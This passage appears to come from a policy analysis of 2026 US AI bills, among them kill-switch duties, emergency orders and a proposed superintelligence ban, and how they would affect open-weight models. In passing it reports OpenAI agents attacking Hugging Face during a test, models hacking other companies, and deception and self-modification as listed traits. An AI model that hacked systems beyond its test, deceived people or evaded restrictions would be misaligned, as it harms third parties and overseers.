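Ball's objection is stronger about delay. The bill does not limit how long testing may take, how much material the Secretary may request, or when a developer has done enough to count as participating. An official who disliked a planned release could keep asking for more, and the developer would risk at least $1 million a day by going ahead. The bill also lacks the prompt decision and quick court hearing that *Freedman v. Maryland* required of film censors. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that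 the bill provides no new money, which makes slow testing more likely. It calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", even though the department would gain no formal regulatory power.

In the bill's statement of purpose, the sponsors say the tests would give Congress evidence on which to base later rules. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Hawley calls the bill "pretty modest" and argues that the government needs some way to track national security risks. "Modest" fairly describes the tests but not the ban on deploying a model without them. Letting cooperative developers release their models after a set deadline would remove most of Ball's objection without reducing the evidence much.

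The bill would have affected few open models so far, since neither Llama 3.1 405B nor any Chinese model released by mid-October 2026 was estimated to exceed the threshold. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would ordinarily require a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at the same time as its release, but not to obtain approval. The bill counts releasing weights as a substantial modification, so a company that had already sold access to a closed model would have to report again if it published the weights.

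Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks. The organisation could recommend corrections but not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop a release.

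The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out how such an order would work:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
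3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
4. The developer can then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. Before this point, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

A developer might therefore have to wait more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

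The Secretary could use this power to stop publication only if there were a reason to think that a particular model posed a present or impending danger. To act before the weights became public, officials would have to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning, but the bill does not guarantee them early access.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the June 2026 action against Anthropic on that ground, officials would have to follow these steps instead of sending an export-control letter.

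### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the day of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill about shutting models down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.
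- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

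The bill requires no approval before release, and it probably does not cover a company that only posts weights for download. It is harder to apply to a company that sells hosted access to a model and also publishes the weights. If the duty to shut down the "technology" covers only the copies that the company runs, publishing the weights does not affect that duty. If it covers every copy, the company could never comply after publishing, so the bill would in effect ban the largest sellers from releasing their weights.

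SB 1047 resolved this problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. Lieu and Moran leave the problem to Homeland Security, which would update the definitions every year and have to consider how companies make their weights available.

In an August interview, Lieu said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Yet the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The printed text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, so the drafters could not have had that attack in mind. They could easily change the bill to cover such attacks by limiting the exclusion to events that stay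 inside the test environment.

### Waiting periods and the Senate draft

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill has no compute threshold and covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. This would include small specialised models, and open models that become dangerous only after fine-tuning.

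The agency could test the model and offer security advice, but it could not forbid the release. A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

The AI Safety Board bill, also in the Senate, would give the government 45 days of access before release. That is longer than Warner's period but still too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025. Delaying release could still be useful if software companies used the time to repair flaws that the model had found. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill.

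A draft by a group of Senate negotiators goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Of the six proposals, this draft comes closest to requiring approval, since officials could apparently refuse a release because of what a model can do.

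Its effect on open weights would depend on whether officials judged a model with its safeguards in place or removed. A duty of care would also create the same uncertainty for open developers as SB 1047's reasonable-care standard. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. As of early December, the text of the negotiators' draft does not appear to be public.

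### Copies already in circulation

Suppose an American company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and thousands of people download it. A month later, researchers discover that a fine-tuned copy can take over hospital networks.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company that had cooperated with the tests would have no further duty to act. A company that had not cooperated could end the daily fine by joining the programme, but the copies would stay where they were.

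The FRONTIER Act deals with modified copies most directly. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an emergency order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. The company would have to take down its files, and a website that hosted them on its behalf would probably have to do the same. A stranger who had downloaded the model and worked alone would not be bound, even if his copy was attacking hospitals, though ordinary criminal law would cover the attack.

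Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could make a company switch off its hosted version of a model and notify users "to the extent practicable". The bill contains nothing about copies of the model that other people hold.

Warner's bill has the least workable remedy. A developer that skipped the 21-day access period could avoid prosecution by withdrawing the model from commerce within seven days of a warning and giving the agency access. The publisher of an open model could delete its own files but could not prove that the model was no longer in circulation. The fine runs only while a model "controlled by that person" is available, so the developer might argue that it stopped when the official download page closed, and a court would have to decide.

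None of these four texts would require private users to delete their copies. Such a requirement would be as hard to enforce as a ban on Kimi K3, and for large models an order to cloud companies would again be more useful. The FRONTIER Act could bind a cloud company working with the developer, but it is unclear from the text whether it could bind one that only downloaded the weights and sold access to them.

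| Proposal | Could the government stop publication? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Until the developer cooperates with testing | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, by emergency order | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Unclear, depends on later rules | Introduced; no reported vote |
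| Secure A.I. Development Act | For 21 days | Introduced; no reported vote |
| AI Safety Board bill | For 45 days | Blocked by Senator Cruz |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Apparently yes | No public text |

The bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship at the same time, because Democrats will control the Senate.

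### Voluntary review and the White House accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) dates to 2 June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing and offers developers a voluntary government review of new models before release. An open-weight developer has more to gain from this review than a closed one, since it cannot fix the model after release. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline, so the models that most need testing may not get it.

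The order binds federal agencies but not Congress, which could still pass a licensing law. It reassured companies only briefly, because the export order against Anthropic followed ten days later.

Pressure for binding rules grew after the summer's incidents, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. But on 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord allows for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to regulate itself.

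Auditors could help make open weights safer if they tested altered versions of a model before publication and the company heeded their findings. Under a voluntary accord, a company can publish the weights despite the auditors' objections. The accord doesn't cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

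### The bargain over state laws

Many technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, which gives legislators something to offer in return for binding federal duties. The companies' first attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans put into a 2025 budget bill, offered almost nothing in return. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that protected child safety laws and her state's law against imitating artists' voices. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz complained the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had not backed out. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

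Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

By June 2026 House negotiators were offering a more balanced trade. Their draft would have suspended state laws for three years while adding federal audits (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would override state laws with no time limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois,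 although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override laws that already exist.

The act's override of state law may not cover a ban on releasing dangerous models, which SB 1047 would have imposed, because such a ban is not clearly about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Read literally, the act could remove the states' mild disclosure rules but leave them free to adopt a much stricter test for release. Its drafters probably did not intend this, and a court might read the clause more broadly.

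On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. California could keep or tighten its own rules, and developers would still have to follow different laws in different states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

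That would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The figure is weak evidence because almost all of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes would follow. But companies have a practical interest in following one set of rules, so they would have less reason to support Trahan's new version.

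Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are openings for legislation because members of both parties want safety rules, but that divided government will make the outcome uncertain. Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If a bill gives companies no relief from state laws, its sponsors will have to persuade him to sign it for the safety provisions alone.

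## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and its prison terms

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and stop work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written rules for them. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Most of the other bills before Congress would let a developer release a model after a test, a report or a waiting period. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

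### What the bill would ban

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines it as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could devise and successfully carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The second definition could include a narrower system that is exceptionally good at, say, hacking and deception.

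The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains and omits the words about modification. Those words would have mattered for open weights because they account for what a published model could do after fine-tuning.

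The ban also covers systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. They include the capacity to:

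- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

This part of the bill therefore addresses both weapons uplift and loss of control. It also appears to apply to models of any size, so a small model trained on biological data might be illegal if it helped with weapon design.

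The pause would apply only to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure each year. The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few large departments fill every post, so the length of the pause could depend on how "fully staffed" is defined.

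After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

### Publishing, downloading and fine-tuning

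The sponsors' announcement does not mention open weights, but the bill would almost certainly restrict publishing them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would bar anyone from acquiring or distributing superintelligence and require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Posting weights online is distribution in the ordinary sense, because it gives copies to strangers.

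Publishing a model may also count as deployment, which would need separate approval. California's SB 53 and the Risk Evaluation Act both define deployment to include publication. Even under a narrower definition, the developer would need authorisation to distribute the model. The department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet or disabled, but once a model was published, it could do this only to the copies it found. Officials would therefore have good reason to refuse permission in doubtful cases.

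During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, but people could apparently keep using models that were already public. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, so a hospital that had downloaded it could keep running it but could not fine-tune it on its own records. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold amount, so the hospital could both run and fine-tune it.

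The pause is based on the computing power that went into the original model, so even a small amount of fine-tuning would break it. A person could fine-tune a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B on eight rented H100 chips for about $20 an hour, at the rental price assumed earlier. California's legislators protected such people in SB 1047 with a $10 million minimum. The Standard's account of the pause mentions no such minimum.

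It is slightly less certain that the fine-tuning would also be a crime. According to the sponsors' release, anyone who violates or circumvents the bill's "pauses and prohibitions" would face penalties, and these would cover the fine-tuning. The Standard reports that prison terms apply to reckless breaches of "certain provisions". If the pause is one of those provisions, someone who knew about it and fine-tuned the model anyway could face up to 20 years in prison.

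The ban on possession would affect even more people. If researchers discovered that a popular open-weight model could help a novice make a weapon, everyone who had downloaded it would possess a banned system and would have to delete it to comply. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the other bills would not apply to those private copies. Sanders and Casar's bill addresses copies already in circulation, but the government would have no way to find them all.

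### Who could go to prison

Tom's Guide reports that certain decision-makers at AI companies could face prison under the act, as could individuals outside those companies. In both cases, prosecutors would have to show recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means that a person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it.

Suppose a chief executive learns from her staff that anyone can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and that it may then give expert help with pathogens. She publishes the weights without ordering further tests. Prosecutors could argue that she was reckless even if she hoped the model was safe. Under existing export law, they would normally have to prove that she knew she was breaking the law. An executive who tested the model carefully but wrongly concluded it was safe should avoid conviction under either standard. But the jury would have to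 decide how large the risk had looked at the time, and the 2025 laboratory trial shows how unclear the evidence of risk can be.

Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter. If the company had already published its weights, forfeiture would not remove the copies that others had downloaded.

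### How the offence compares with nuclear-weapons law

Sanders and Casar defend the 20-year maximum as similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law contains several nuclear offences, and they differ in what the accused must have known or intended:

| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Sanders and Casar bill | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |
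| Developing, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power | Wilfulness | Up to 20 years |
| Dealing in weapons-grade material without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Disclosing secret data on nuclear weapons | Reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to do so |

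The 20-year figure has a precedent in the law on foreign terrorist powers. The sponsors understate the nuclear penalty for someone who builds a bomb at home, since the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years. But that act requires a knowing violation, while the bill would require only recklessness.

The difference is greatest for possession. An atomic weapon is a device built mainly to be a weapon, so its owner almost certainly knows what it is. A model with a precursor trait might be an ordinary programming assistant, and people might discover the trait only when someone invents a new way to prompt it. A user who kept the model after reading a worrying test result could be reckless without intending harm.

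Weights are also information, so publishing them is more like disclosing nuclear secrets than building a bomb. Someone who discloses such secrets with reason to believe they will be misused, but without intending it, faces at most ten years in prison, half the bill's maximum.

The nuclear comparison is therefore reasonable for a company that deliberately builds superintelligence, if the sponsors are right about the danger, but it is a poor fit for a student who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

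### The case for prison terms

Sanders argues that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" cannot be left to write their own rules. His office pointed out that leading AI companies had said they would halt or pause development if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards. It complained that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

Existing fines give executives little reason to take such steps. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Meta took in every three minutes in 2024. Legislators could set much higher fines, as the EU has, but shareholders would pay them, whereas a prison sentence would punish the executive who made the decision.

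The permanence of a release strengthens the argument for prison terms. After most corporate crimes, a court can order the company to repair the damage or compensate the victims. Nobody can take back published weights, as Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI said when he defended his team's proposal for jail terms in 2024. The penalty therefore has to deter a release before it happens, even when the person responsible may expect to make a fortune from it.

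Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Anyone who agrees with him will find it odd that the law punishes tax fraud with prison but not the pursuit of superintelligence.

### The case against

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it had harmed no one, and that the bill's definitions already cover current models. The sponsors say in their own release that today's AI can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill lists.

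Schlangen also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could disagree about whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, and the answer could determine whether someone goes to prison.

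A court might read the automation clause more narrowly, to cover only systems that can run the whole research process without people, and a press release would not bind the judge. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and a phrase like "could lead to" superintelligence is open to challenge on that ground. The bill would be easier to defend in court if the department first published tests for each trait and prosecutors could charge only people who ignored a failed test or a direct order.

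The second objection is that a ban could slow research. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific discoveries. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI, and says the bill would not pause all systems.

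The bill could also hinder safety research. A team that repeated OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss on a model above the threshold during the pause would break the law as soon as it started. If the experiment succeeded, the team would also possess a banned system. Without an exemption for approved testing, the bill would discourage one of the best ways to find out whether a model is safe to publish.

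Opponents also question what an American ban would achieve if other countries kept developing the technology. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the prospect of China continuing alone as a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

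The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and support them with export controls. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Those treaties relied partly on satellites and inspectors to count missiles. Nobody can count the copies of a file, so an agreement to limit AI would more likely depend on inspecting data centres. Until such an agreement existed, a Chinese company could publish a model with every trait on the list, and in practice only Americans who downloaded it would risk prison.

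### Reactions to the bill

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. These endorsements do not show how many of their colleagues agree.

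Some groups that share the sponsors' concern did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

President Trump rejected the idea of a ban the day before the bill was introduced, telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he was probably talking about AI in general. Even on that reading, he firmly opposes a pause, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

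### After the November election

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that begins in January. Lau and colleagues put the seat counts at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Two polls that autumn measured public concern about AI, though neither included a question about prison terms. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. An AP-NORC poll in September had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

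Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original supporters of the House bill, called on Democrats to make a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence their top priorities "on day 1". In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Asked how that would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

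Democratic leaders have not committed to a ban or agreed on who should handle AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the party leadership on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

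Other members are working on milder measures. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement but would not forbid it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond when AI systems malfunction.

In early December Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people cannot control. The same week a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

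There is no sign of enough votes to pass a ban. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, the party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. S. 5493 is still with the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10538 with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Like the other pending bills, both will lapse in early January.
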